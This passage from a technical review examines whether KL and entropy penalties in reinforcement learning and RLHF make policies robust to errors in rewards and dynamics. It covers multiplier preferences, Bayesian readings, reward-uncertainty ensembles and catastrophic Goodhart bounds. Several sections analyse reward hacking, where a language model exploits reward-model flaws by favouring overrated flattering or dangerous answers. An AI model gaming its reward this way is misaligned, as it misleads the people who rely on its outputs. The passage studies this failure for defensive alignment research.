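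They acknowledge that their set differs from the KL sets in earlier work, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust for those sets. They also warn that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute without a good model of the dynamics, unless the dynamics are equally random in every state, which makes the entropy term constant.

### Experiments with obstacles, masses and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are better evidence that entropy helps than their theorem is. In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. They trained the arm once with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and once, using the same code, with a coefficient of 0.00001. They then placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck's starting position and the goal. The arm trained with the smaller coefficient always used one route and almost always hit the blocks, while the arm trained with the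 larger coefficient had learned many routes and often got around them.

In another test, they moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. All the policies did well without a disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient handled larger displacements.

The most demanding test was a peg-insertion task in which an optimization algorithm searched for the hole position that most damaged each policy's performance. Both methods succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. Only MaxEnt RL still solved the task when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither method solved it at larger distances.

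They also compared MaxEnt RL with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods by Tessler and colleagues that train an agent against a second player that interferes with it. They tested the policies on simulated running and hopping tasks with body masses different from those in training. Over five random seeds and 30 test episodes per policy, MaxEnt RL with a large entropy coefficient was at least competitive with both methods.

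The comparison was somewhat uneven because MaxEnt RL used a newer learning algorithm. To check whether this explained the result, Eysenbach and Levine gave the older methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, although PR-MDP with a larger network became the best method on the hopping task when the masses were large.

Random noise alone did not reproduce the benefit. In a navigation task, the MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically near a costly region and more randomly later, where it had room. It often got past a new L-shaped obstacle. An ordinary policy with added noise could also get past the obstacle, but only by entering the costly region.

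The theorem does not explain these results. An obstacle blocks some transitions that were possible in training, so p0/p is infinite and the new dynamics lie outside the robust set at every budget. The simulators also compute the next state deterministically from the current state and action, whereas the theorem requires transitions with finite entropy. The navigation reward can be negative because it subtracts 10 for entering an obstacle, but the theorem requires positive rewards.

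A simpler explanation fits better. A policy trained with an entropy bonus learns several solutions when several are nearly as good as the best, and a local change rarely blocks all of them. This explanation predicts little protection where only one good solution exists, or where a change such as slippery ground affects every route equally. It also explains why the coefficient matters, since a small bonus gives the agent little reason to learn a second route. The mass tests fit less obviously, because a heavier body affects every way of running.

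### A penalty that depends on the value function

Derman and colleagues found in 2021 that a penalty on the policy alone does not make an agent exactly robust to uncertain transitions, because the damage from a changed transition depends on the value of the next states.

Suppose that in each state the adversary can add any table of numbers P(s′,a) to the transition probabilities, as long as the table's length, measured as before, is at most κ. The agent then loses up to γκ·‖V‖·‖π‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of the list of all state values. If the adversary can also alter rewards by a vector of length at most ρ, the full penalty in each state is

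‖π‖·( ρ + γκ·‖V‖ )

The first term is the earlier penalty for uncertain rewards. The second is new and penalizes both the policy and the value function, which is why the method is called twice regularized. The result is an equality, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's is a lower bound. Derman and colleagues call the earlier dynamics result weak because it is only a bound and applies only to particular sets. They also object that its analysis treats rewards and transitions separately, although a real model may be wrong about both.

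The equality allows altered probabilities that don't add up to one, so the adversary can remove probability. If there are two possible next states and both are worth 10, no change that keeps the probabilities valid can affect the expected value. But with γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, the formula still subtracts 0.64 from the value of a deterministic policy, while the KL adversary would subtract nothing. Derman and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues (2022) with a version that restricts the adversary to valid probabilities. That version is less conservative but takes more computation.

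The method also tolerates only small errors when the agent looks far ahead. To guarantee that planning converges, Derman and colleagues require κ to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the limit is about 0.001.

As with uncertain rewards, the formula keeps planning fast. On a 5 × 5 grid, ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds, twice-regularized planning 0.03 seconds, and standard robust planning about two minutes. In a second task, a rover had to cross a 10 × 10 grid with rocks. Derman and colleagues trained it with moves that always went as intended, then made its moves increasingly random. The twice-regularized and standard robust policies handled the change about equally well, and both were less sensitive to it than the ordinary policy.

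They then trained neural networks on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and driving a car out of a valley. After training, they changed physical properties such as gravity and mass, in some tests abruptly at step 20. Across five seeds, the twice-regularized agent performed about as well as the robust one and usually better than the ordinary one, though all three did about the same when the pole's mass changed. When gravity changed in the car problem, the twice-regularized agent was much more robust than the other two.

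The penalty's robustness may not have caused these gains. In the learning experiments, the adversary acts on each state and action separately, with the same κ and ρ everywhere. The factor ‖π‖ then disappears, and the penalty becomes ρ + γκ·‖V‖ for every action in every state. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change which policy is best if the process never ends. In the three control problems, episodes end, but the reward is essentially a fixed amount per step, so the subtraction only rescales it. An agent that solved the problem exactly would therefore behave the same way with or without the penalty. The differences that Derman and colleagues measured must come from how the penalty affected learning, or from chance variation between runs.

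A penalty that changed the best policy would need a radius that varies with the state or action, so that it subtracts more value where the designer trusts the model less. The KL recursion has a similar effect with a single θ. It subtracts more where the possible next states differ widely in value, which is why the rover avoids the cliff.

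## Whether the penalty amounts to multiplier preferences

The robust planner that avoided the cliff used Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences directly. The KL-penalized objective has the opposite sign from multiplier preferences, although both use the same divergence and the penalty's worst-case identity also has an adversary. The signs differ because an adversary chooses the distribution in multiplier preferences, while the agent chooses it in the penalized objective. The penalized objective does belong to a wider family of preferences that includes the multiplier kind, but it would also be a multiplier criterion only if the designer held peculiar beliefs about how the reward model errs.

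### The same formula with opposite signs

| | Multiplier preferences | KL-penalized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the distribution | An adversary | The agent |
| Problem | min over p of E_p[u] + θ·KL(p‖q) | max over π of E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) |
| Solution | p ∝ q·exp(−u/θ) | π ∝ π0·exp(r/τ) |
| Value | −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] | τ log E_π0[exp(r/τ)] |
| Value in the example | 0.069 | 0.297 |

The last row uses the earlier example of plain, detailed and flattering responses. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, their reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and both coefficients equal 1. The average reward under the reference is 0.12. The adversary's value is below this average because it cuts the probability of the flattering response from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. The agent instead raises that probability from 1 percent to 15 percent, which lifts the value above the average.

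Ortega and Lee point out that the formula τ log E[exp(r/τ)] covers both cases, because setting τ = −θ gives the multiplier value. They associate positive τ with a cooperative environment and negative τ with an adversarial one. Someone who valued a lottery with an average prize of 0.12 at 0.297 would be risk-seeking.

The coefficients also have opposite effects on the imagined adversary. Raising τ strengthens it in the worst-case identity, while raising θ weakens it in multiplier preferences.

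This rules out the simplest argument for the robust reading, that both criteria contain a KL term with a coefficient. The reading could still be correct, because the comparison so far has left out errors in the reward.

### Reward functions as states of the world

In decision theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the decision maker does not know which state is true. The strongest argument for the robust reading treats each possible true reward function as a state and each policy as an act. The outcome of policy π when the true reward function is r′ is then a lottery over amounts of reward, with average E_π[r′].

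This setup separates two kinds of randomness. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, illustrates the difference with Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. Expected utility cannot explain this, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of one half in both urns.

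Multiplier preferences can explain a preference for known odds over unknown ones. They average over known odds in the ordinary way and let the adversary distort only the unknown odds. If a winning bet is worth 10, a losing bet is worth 0 and θ = 5, a bet on the known urn is worth 5 and a bet on the unknown urn is worth about 2.8. The agent knows the probabilities of its own responses, so its random choice of response is like a draw from the known urn, while the reward model's error is like a draw from the unknown urn. The value τ log E_π0[exp(r/τ)] is an average over responses whose rewards are assumed known, so by itself it does not represent any attitude towards reward error.

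The worst-case identity does involve reward error, because it equates the penalized objective with the lowest average reward that a policy can earn under any reward function in a fixed set. This is a case of max-min expected utility, the criterion that Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized. Their decision maker evaluates each act by its expected utility under the worst distribution in a set of probability distributions over states. Here the states are the permitted reward functions and the set contains every distribution over them, so some worst-case distribution puts all its probability on a single function.

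The penalized objective is therefore also a variational preference, a type that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, define by the criterion

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

The ambiguity index c(p) is the adversary's cost for choosing the distribution p. Setting c(p) = θ·KL(p‖q) gives multiplier preferences, and the zero-or-infinite cost of a hard robust set gives max-min expected utility, which covers the KL-penalized objective. (The version of the game in which the adversary pays for changing rewards does not fit as it stands. The lowest value of c must be exactly zero, but the adversary can make its price negative by raising rewards.)

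By Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' test, the more uncertainty-averse of two variational preferences with the same u is the one with the lower index. A higher τ lowers the index by adding reward functions to the set, while a higher θ raises it. The two coefficients therefore work in opposite directions under the robust reading too.

Uncertainty aversion, one of the axioms for variational preferences, requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. For policies, mixing means randomizing. In the three-response example at τ = 1, always giving the detailed answer has a penalized value of −1.41 and always flattering has −1.61. Tossing a fair coin between them has −0.81, which is better than either. An agent that maximized expected reward would value the coin toss at 2, halfway between its values for the two answers. The robust reading is right on this point, since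 a KL-penalized agent values randomization the way an uncertainty-averse decision maker values a hedge.

### What singles out the multiplier case

Strzalecki's main theorem shows that one further axiom, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, distinguishes multiplier preferences from other variational preferences. If two acts have the same outcome unless some event E happens, the principle requires that their ranking depend only on their outcomes when E happens. Changing the shared outcome therefore cannot reverse the ranking. If at least three separate events matter to the decision maker and a technical continuity condition holds, a variational preference satisfies the principle exactly when it is a multiplier preference.

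KL divergence follows from the sure-thing principle, which is surprising because the axiom doesn't involve relative entropy. Strzalecki shows that this principle and the other axioms together require the decision maker to rank acts by the average of φ(u(f)), for some increasing function φ. Under variational preferences, adding the same amount to every act's utility in every state must also leave the ranking unchanged. Only two kinds of φ meet both requirements, a straight line and the negative exponential −exp(−u/θ). The straight line gives ordinary expected utility. The negative exponential gives the same ranking as the multiplier value, and no divergence other than KL leads to a criterion of this form.

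The worst-case criterion fails the sure-thing principle. Suppose one act pays 5 and another pays 3 if the true reward function belongs to a certain group, and both pay 0 otherwise. The worst case is 0 for both, so they tie. If both instead pay 10 otherwise, the worst cases are 5 and 3, so the first act is preferred even though only the shared outcome has changed. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* derives max-min preferences from a different axiom, certainty independence, under which mixing two acts with the same sure outcome never changes their ranking. Strzalecki notes that this axiom is enough to distinguish a multiplier preference with a finite θ from expected utility.

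However, the acts in this counterexample are not policies. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the true rewards, so it cannot be a fixed 0 for one group of reward functions and a fixed 5 for another. The designer chooses only among policies, so a multiplier criterion could rank every policy exactly as the penalized objective does and differ from it only in how it ranks acts that are not policies.

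### Beliefs that would produce a KL penalty

To apply multiplier preferences to reward error, the designer needs a reference model q, a best guess about how probable each true reward function r* is. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = −θ log E_q[ exp( −E_π[r*]/θ ) ]

Some choices of q make this equal to the penalized objective, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. (The calculations that follow are original and not published results.)

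A natural first guess is that each score has an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². A policy's average reward is then normal with variance σ²·Σπ(y)², which gives

V(π) = E_π[r] − (σ²/2θ)·Σ π(y)²

This penalizes the sum of squared probabilities, so it encourages the policy to spread probability across responses, but the reference policy has no influence. In the three-response example with σ = θ = 1, the best policy always flatters.

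The reference policy does matter if the designer trusts the scores of rare responses less. If the error for response y has variance v/π0(y), the penalty becomes (v/2θ)·Σπ(y)²/π0(y). Up to a constant, this is the α-divergence penalty with α = 2 and τ = v/θ. With v = θ = 1, the standard deviation of the error is about 1 for the plain answer and 10 for the flattering one. The best policy then gives the flattering answer 4 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent under the KL penalty. Normally distributed errors can therefore justify a penalty for leaving the reference policy, but not the KL penalty.

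An exact match requires a stranger belief:

r*(y) = r(y) + τ log π0(y) + τX(y)

where the X(y) are independent and satisfy E[exp(−tX)] = exp(t log t) for every t > 0. Because they are independent, the average inside V(π) splits into a product, with one factor for each response:

E_q[exp(−E_π[r*]/θ)] = exp( −E_π[r + τ log π0]/θ ) · Π E[ exp(−τπ(y)X(y)/θ) ]

Each factor has t = τπ(y)/θ. The logarithms of the factors add up to (τ/θ)·( Σ π log π + log(τ/θ) ), and multiplying the logarithm of the whole expression by −θ gives

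V(π) = E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) − τ log(τ/θ)

With three or more responses, no other belief with independent errors gives the KL penalty, except the same belief with a constant added to all the rewards. When the errors are independent, the penalty is a sum with one term per response. Matching the KL penalty fixes each term up to that constant, and each term determines the distribution of its response's error.

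The required X exists and follows what physicists call the Landau distribution, which they use to describe how much energy a fast particle loses in a thin layer of matter. The probability that X exceeds a large number x is about 1/x, so the upper tail is heavy. The lower tail is extremely light, because the probability that X falls below −a is at most exp(−exp(a − 1)).

At τ = 1, the designer must therefore believe that each response has about a 1 percent chance of being worth over 100 points more than r + log π0, and a chance below 2 in a billion of being worth over 4 points less. Under this belief, every response has infinite expected true reward, so a designer who fully trusted it could not rank policies by expected reward. Designers usually worry about the opposite error, where a response scores well but is worth very little.

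In this belief, the caution about rare responses comes from the fixed term τ log π0, with which the designer in effect marks down the flattering answer by 4.6 points. Before the random part is added, the plain, detailed and flattering answers are worth −0.1, −1.4 and −1.6. The random part only gives a reason to spread probability among the responses.

The adversary coefficient θ appears only in the constant, so a designer would choose the same policy whether they distrusted this belief slightly or deeply. In Strzalecki's theory, choices among acts determine θ once the scale of u is fixed, and he suggests measuring it by how much people would pay to switch from the unknown urn to the known one. Here, choices among policies cannot determine θ. The coefficient τ does affect the choice of policy, but it measures the spread of the errors, not distrust of a model.

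Correlated errors allow a more sensible belief. If M is the largest of the same independent X(y), we can weight each draw by exp(−τM/θ), which makes draws with a large M rarer, and then subtract M from every X(y). Because a policy's probabilities add up to one, the subtraction multiplies exp(−E_π[r*]/θ) by exp(τM/θ). This cancels the weight, so V(π) changes only by a constant. No true reward can now exceed r + τ log π0, and the probability of a large shortfall falls roughly exponentially with its size, on a scale set by θ.

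This is closer to what designers fear. But the belief now depends on θ, so a designer's best guess about reward errors has to change with how much they distrust that guess. Hansen and Sargent use separate terms for the best guess, q, and the degree of trust in it, θ. If θ changes while the belief about reward errors stays fixed, the criterion generally stops producing a KL penalty.

Any belief that reproduces the KL penalty must also discount each response by τ log(1/π0(y)), up to a common constant, because this is the penalty for a policy that always gives that response. A larger discount for rarer responses is reasonable, since the reward model was probably trained on few examples like them. But the discount depends only on the reference probability, so an ordinary answer in unusual words gets the same discount as an equally rare answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The penalized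 objective can therefore be written as a multiplier criterion, but only if the designer chooses the belief to fit the penalty.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

A different interpretation needs no adversary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original language model as a prior distribution over texts and the reward as evidence. As in control as inference, they introduce an imaginary event O, "this text is optimal", with probability exp(r/τ). (Their proof assumes that rewards are never above zero, so that this is a valid probability.) Bayes' rule gives

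P(y | O) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

which is the KL-penalized policy. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and τ = 1, the policy is the original model conditioned on producing an inoffensive text.

For any policy π, Jensen's inequality gives

log P(O) ≥ E_π[r]/τ − KL(π‖π0)

with equality only when π is the posterior. Training on the penalized objective therefore raises a lower bound on log P(O), a method that statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and describes it as mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, because a larger τ makes exp(r/τ) vary less between texts.

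Filtering responses from the reference model can produce the same policy without any training. Each response is kept with probability exp((r − 3)/τ), where 3 is the highest reward in the example. At τ = 1 this keeps 5 percent of plain answers, 14 percent of detailed ones and every flattering one, or about one draw in 15 overall. Among the responses kept, the three types have the same probabilities as under the KL-penalized policy. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering and fine-tuning as two ways to approximate the same target distribution.

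The Bayesian and robust readings give the same policy but different purposes for the penalty. Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned with distribution collapse, in which a model trained only to maximize reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They argue that collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a designer with a perfect reward would still need the penalty. If the penalty's only purpose were to protect against reward errors, that designer should set τ to zero.

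They support their view by comparing training methods. Reward maximization without a divergence term makes language models degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence that is not equivalent to any reward objective, works about as well as KL-penalized training. They conclude that the penalized method succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. The argument is reasonable for fluency and variety, but it provides no evidence about whether the target distribution is the right one.

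Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and discuss its errors separately, as a limitation of RLHF. They mention that models can exploit flaws in the reward model, and that annotators in two influential studies agreed only 68 and 72 percent of the time. They also admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance for choosing settings such as τ. That view treats the reward as evidence without allowing for errors in it, so any errors carry over into the posterior.

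The posterior is the penalized policy, so it has the same worst-case guarantee. But an adversarial interpretation isn't evidence that the policy suits a designer who fears reward errors, because, as Ortega and Lee note, for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it optimal.

### Adding an adversary for uncertain scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply both the Bayesian and the adversarial approach to a reward model whose scores are uncertain. They replace the single score r(y) with a probability distribution over the reward of each response, and ask which single number, the effective reward, to use in the KL-penalized objective.

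In the Bayesian approach, they average the probability of O over the possible rewards. The effective reward is then

τ log E[exp(r/τ)]

where the average is over the uncertain reward of one response. By Jensen's inequality this is at least the mean score, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. In the adversarial approach, an adversary distorts the distribution of the reward and pays θ per unit of KL, which gives

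−θ log E[exp(−r/θ)]

Under Hansen and Sargent's criterion, uncertainty lowers the effective reward. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², their criterion gives μ − σ²/(2θ), while maximizing reward with a KL penalty gives μ + σ²/(2τ), where θ and τ are the penalty weights.

Suppose the mean scores in the example are still 0, 1 and 3, but the reward model is sure only about the plain answer. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the detailed answer and 2 for the flattering one. With the KL penalty fixed at τ = 1, the treatments give:

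| Treatment of uncertainty | Effective reward of flattering | Probability of flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| Mean score only | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Adversary, θ = 4 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Adversary, θ = 1 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The ordinary KL penalty corresponds to the second row and does not account for the spread of the scores. Two responses with the same mean score and the same reference probability get the same probability under the policy, even if one score is certain and the other is very uncertain. Extending the Bayesian reading consistently is worse for a designer who fears reward hacking, because the policy then favors responses with uncertain scores.

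Hahami and colleagues use one coefficient for both the policy penalty and the adversary, which turns the normal case into μ − σ²/(2τ). They present this as a principled default with no extra parameter to tune, but they also state that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide" and that they tie them for simplicity. The exponential formula follows from the adversary's problem, which doesn't require θ = τ. When the coefficients are tied, a designer who strengthens the KL penalty also weakens the adversary, and with a very large shared coefficient, only the mean score matters.

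The adversarial formula yields three rules that Coste and colleagues (2024) proposed for combining the scores that an ensemble of reward models assigns to the same response. It gives the mean score as θ goes to infinity and the lowest score as θ goes to zero. When the scores are normally distributed, it gives exactly the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2θ).

The variance rule can be badly wrong for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 points and the other two give it −1, so the mean is 2.2. At θ = 1 the exact effective reward is 0.54, but the variance rule gives 0.92, which is not cautious enough. At θ = 0.25 the exact value is −0.60, but the variance rule gives −2.92, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an ensemble in which two of ten models flag a suspect response.

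Hahami and colleagues' adversary treats each response separately, so it is less general than a multiplier criterion over whole reward functions. Suppose two responses both have a mean reward of 1 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. At θ = 1, their adversary gives each response an effective reward of 0.5, and a policy that picks evenly between them also gets 0.5. The multiplier criterion gives the even mix 0.75, because the two errors partly cancel. The adversary is the only source of caution about uncertain scores in their objective, but it gives the policy no reason to randomize, so all the randomization comes from the KL penalty.

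The approach needs a reward model that estimates the uncertainty of its scores, which the usual single-score model doesn't do. Hahami and colleagues suggest ensembles, or a Bayesian final layer that gives a normal distribution for each score. With an ensemble of only five members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71 percent, and the exact exponential formula tends to overstate the effective reward. The estimated uncertainty must also match how often the scores are wrong. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates flattery by the same amount, the error doesn't show up as disagreement between their scores, so the adversary has no uncertainty to use against it.

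## What the KL penalty guarantees when the reward model is wrong

The worst-case identity guarantees the floor only if the true reward is in the robust set. A more general bound applies to every policy and every reward model, but it subtracts a term that depends on the size of the reward model's error. This term also depends on how often the reference policy produces badly overrated responses, and it can be infinite.

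### From tokens to whole responses

The reward model scores whole responses, and the divergence of a response is a sum of one contribution per token. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the exact form:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ Σ KL( next token under π ‖ next token under π0 ) ]

The KL divergence between a model and its reference over a whole response is a sum with one term per token. Each term compares the two policies' next-token probabilities given the text so far. A model that diverges from its reference by 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms) has a total divergence of 10 nats over 200 tokens.

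Without discounting, the robust set is also the same at the token and response levels, so only the total error on a response matters. If the adversary's changes to the token rewards meet the condition at every position, their total Δ(y) for a response y satisfies E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] ≤ 1, as follows from averaging over the last token first and working backwards. Conversely, the adversary can split any permitted change to the response's reward into permitted changes at each token.

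*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) relies on the dynamics within a single response being deterministic, so that only the reward can be wrong.

### A bound for every reward error

Write M for the exponential moment of the reward model's error r − r*:

M = E_π0[ exp( (r − r*)/τ ) ]

For any policy π, the true reward is then at least

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) − τ·log M

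The proof uses the tilting argument again. Let π̃ be the policy proportional to π0·exp((r − r*)/τ), which favours whatever the reward model overrates. Then

KL(π‖π̃) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[r − r*]/τ + log M

and this cannot be negative. Multiplying by τ and rearranging gives the bound, which is exact when π = π̃. The worst policy for a given error is thus one that has moved away from the reference only in pursuit of that error.

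The robust set consists of the true rewards for which M is at most 1, so the last term doesn't lower the bound. For true rewards outside the set, the bound still holds but is lower by τ log M. Adding a constant to every proxy score for a prompt doesn't affect the bound, because it changes the proxy reward and τ log M by the same amount. The bound for many prompts averages all three terms over the prompts.

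The proof works for any positive number in place of τ. A developer with a trained model can therefore choose the number that gives the highest floor, which is usually not the value used in training.

### Errors that average out to zero

Suppose the reward model's errors have mean zero on responses drawn from π0. By Jensen's inequality, M is greater than 1 unless every error is zero, so even unbiased noise puts the true reward outside the original robust set.

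If the errors are normally distributed across these responses with standard deviation σ, then M = exp(σ²/2τ²) and the extra cost is

τ log M = σ²/(2τ)

(The normal distribution here describes how a fixed error varies from response to response, not a designer's uncertainty about one response.) A larger number in place of τ lowers this cost but raises the charge for divergence. The total is smallest at σ/√(2·KL), which gives

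E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − σ·√(2·KL(π‖π0))

With σ = 1 and a divergence of 10 nats, the possible loss is 4.5 points. Setting the coefficient on the divergence to 1 would give a bound of 10.5, and setting it to 0.1 would give 6. If a model writes four times as much with the same divergence per token, the possible loss doubles.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the square-root inequality for sub-Gaussian quantities, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. He uses it to limit how much the reward can rise at a given KL divergence, but it also holds for the reward model's error. For somewhat heavier tails, which he calls sub-gamma, the limit has an extra term c·KL, where c is the scale of the tail. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 10 nats, this term raises the possible loss from 4.5 points to 9.5.

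In the normal case, the bound can even guarantee an improvement over the reference policy, which the original floor never did. If the proxy scores are also normal across reference responses, with standard deviation s, the optimal penalized policy raises the average proxy reward by s·√(2·KL). Its average true reward then rises by at least

(s − σ)·√(2·KL)

Optimizing the proxy helps if its errors vary less than its scores do, and a lighter penalty then helps more. If the errors vary more, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

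Mroueh uses the same duality to derive an upper bound on the true reward of a policy trained on the proxy. He says the bound explains why true performance falls when a policy is optimized too far. An upper bound is compatible with such a fall but doesn't imply one, so his result doesn't establish whether a particular error in the proxy will cause harm.

### When the overrated response does harm

In the example of plain, detailed and flattering answers, the reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the first two rewards are correct but the flattering answer's true reward is −5, perhaps because it endorses a dangerous plan.

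At τ = 1, the penalized policy gives the flattering answer 15 percent of the time. Its average proxy reward is 0.63, but its average true reward is about −0.56. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.04, so training on the proxy has made the model worse.

The error on the flattering answer is 8 points, so M = 0.99 + 0.01·e⁸, or about 30.8, and τ log M is about 3.43. Subtracting this from the original floor of 0.30 gives −3.13, a valid but loose bound. Replacing τ with 2.7 in the bound, while keeping the same policy, gives −0.72, which is close to the true value.

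| τ used in training | Probability of the flattering answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 2.28 | −3.48 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.63 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| no training | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A heavier penalty limits the damage, but no finite τ beats the reference. A result from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explains why. They show that training the optimal penalized policy on r changes the average true reward by exactly

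Cov_π0( r*, exp(r/τ)/Z )

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. When τ is large, this is close to Cov_π0(r, r*)/τ. In the example Cov_π0(r, r*) is −0.065, because the response with the highest score is also the worst one. Even the smallest step towards the proxy therefore lowers the true reward. The penalty controls how far the policy moves, not whether it moves in a useful direction.

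Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose estimating this covariance before training, using samples from the reference model. In their tests with reward models, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, although a small τ required more. Measuring true reward this way would require trustworthy ratings of the samples, which may include none of the rare responses that matter most.

### Heavy-tailed errors

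The normal case depends on large errors being extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues study what happens when they are more common. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. The tail of such a distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the exponential moment is infinite for every τ.

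Their first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. To prove this, they raise the probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c, and then let t grow. The mean rises by at least about c, while the divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the probability that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A policy that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds about 15 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 responses also adds about 15 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were exp(−x) instead, exceeding 1,000 in 1 percent of responses or a million in one of 100,000 would each add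 about 10 points, with a divergence of about 10 nats.

Their second theorem covers light tails. If the divergence is bounded, so is the mean, which approaches its original value as the divergence goes to zero. This also follows from the general bound, because a light-tailed quantity has a finite exponential moment for large enough τ.

The third theorem extends the first to language models. It requires a token-level policy that reproduces the chosen distribution over responses, which is possible because appending a token is deterministic and the reward depends only on the final text. Together, the three theorems imply that if true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's in the limit. Kwa and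 colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite for every τ, so no policy maximizes the penalized objective. The theorems prove that bad policies with high objective values exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with true reward. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because training can then raise the proxy reward further by making rare errors more extreme, and must reduce quality elsewhere to stay within the target.

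Kwa and colleagues suggest using a light-tailed or bounded reward to prevent the problem. A bounded reward does limit the damage, because at the optimum no response becomes more than exp(range/τ) times as likely as before, where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. But the error can still be heavy-tailed if some responses are far worse than their scores suggest, and clipping a reward may introduce its own error. They give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designer clipped the profits.

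### Independent errors and dependent ones

The encouraging theorem of Kwa and colleagues, their fourth, assumes that the proxy is the true reward plus an independent, light-tailed error, and that the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. As τ goes to zero, the optimal policy's true reward then grows without bound. (The printed statement omits independence, but the surrounding text makes clear that the theorem needs it.)

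The proof is short when the error is independent of true reward. The weight exp(r/τ) splits into exp(r*/τ) times exp(error/τ), so the policy tilts towards true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. Favouring high error adds to the KL divergence but doesn't change the expected true reward. This argument requires the error's exponential moments to stay finite as τ shrinks. An exponential tail fails this condition, even though it counts as light under the definition above. For example, suppose that under the reference policy true reward is standard normal and the error has tail exp(−x). An optimal policy then exists only for τ above 1, and its expected true reward is 1/τ, which is always below 1.

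Kwa and colleagues also find this pattern without KL divergence, in an agent that picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its original level if the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true reward grows without bound.

Light tails do not guarantee that true reward keeps growing when the error depends on true reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, true reward is standard normal, and the error is zero except when true reward is between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet almost every response with a very high score comes from the noisy middle range. Kwa and colleagues say that average true reward approaches 0 as the score threshold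 rises. The limit should be 1, because within that range a higher true reward makes it easier to pass the threshold, but with either limit true reward stops growing.

Independence is the least plausible assumption here. It would mean a reward model overrates dangerous flattery no more often than good advice. Kwa and colleagues say the assumption seems not to hold in practice, and they suspect this is why earlier work found overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

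### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

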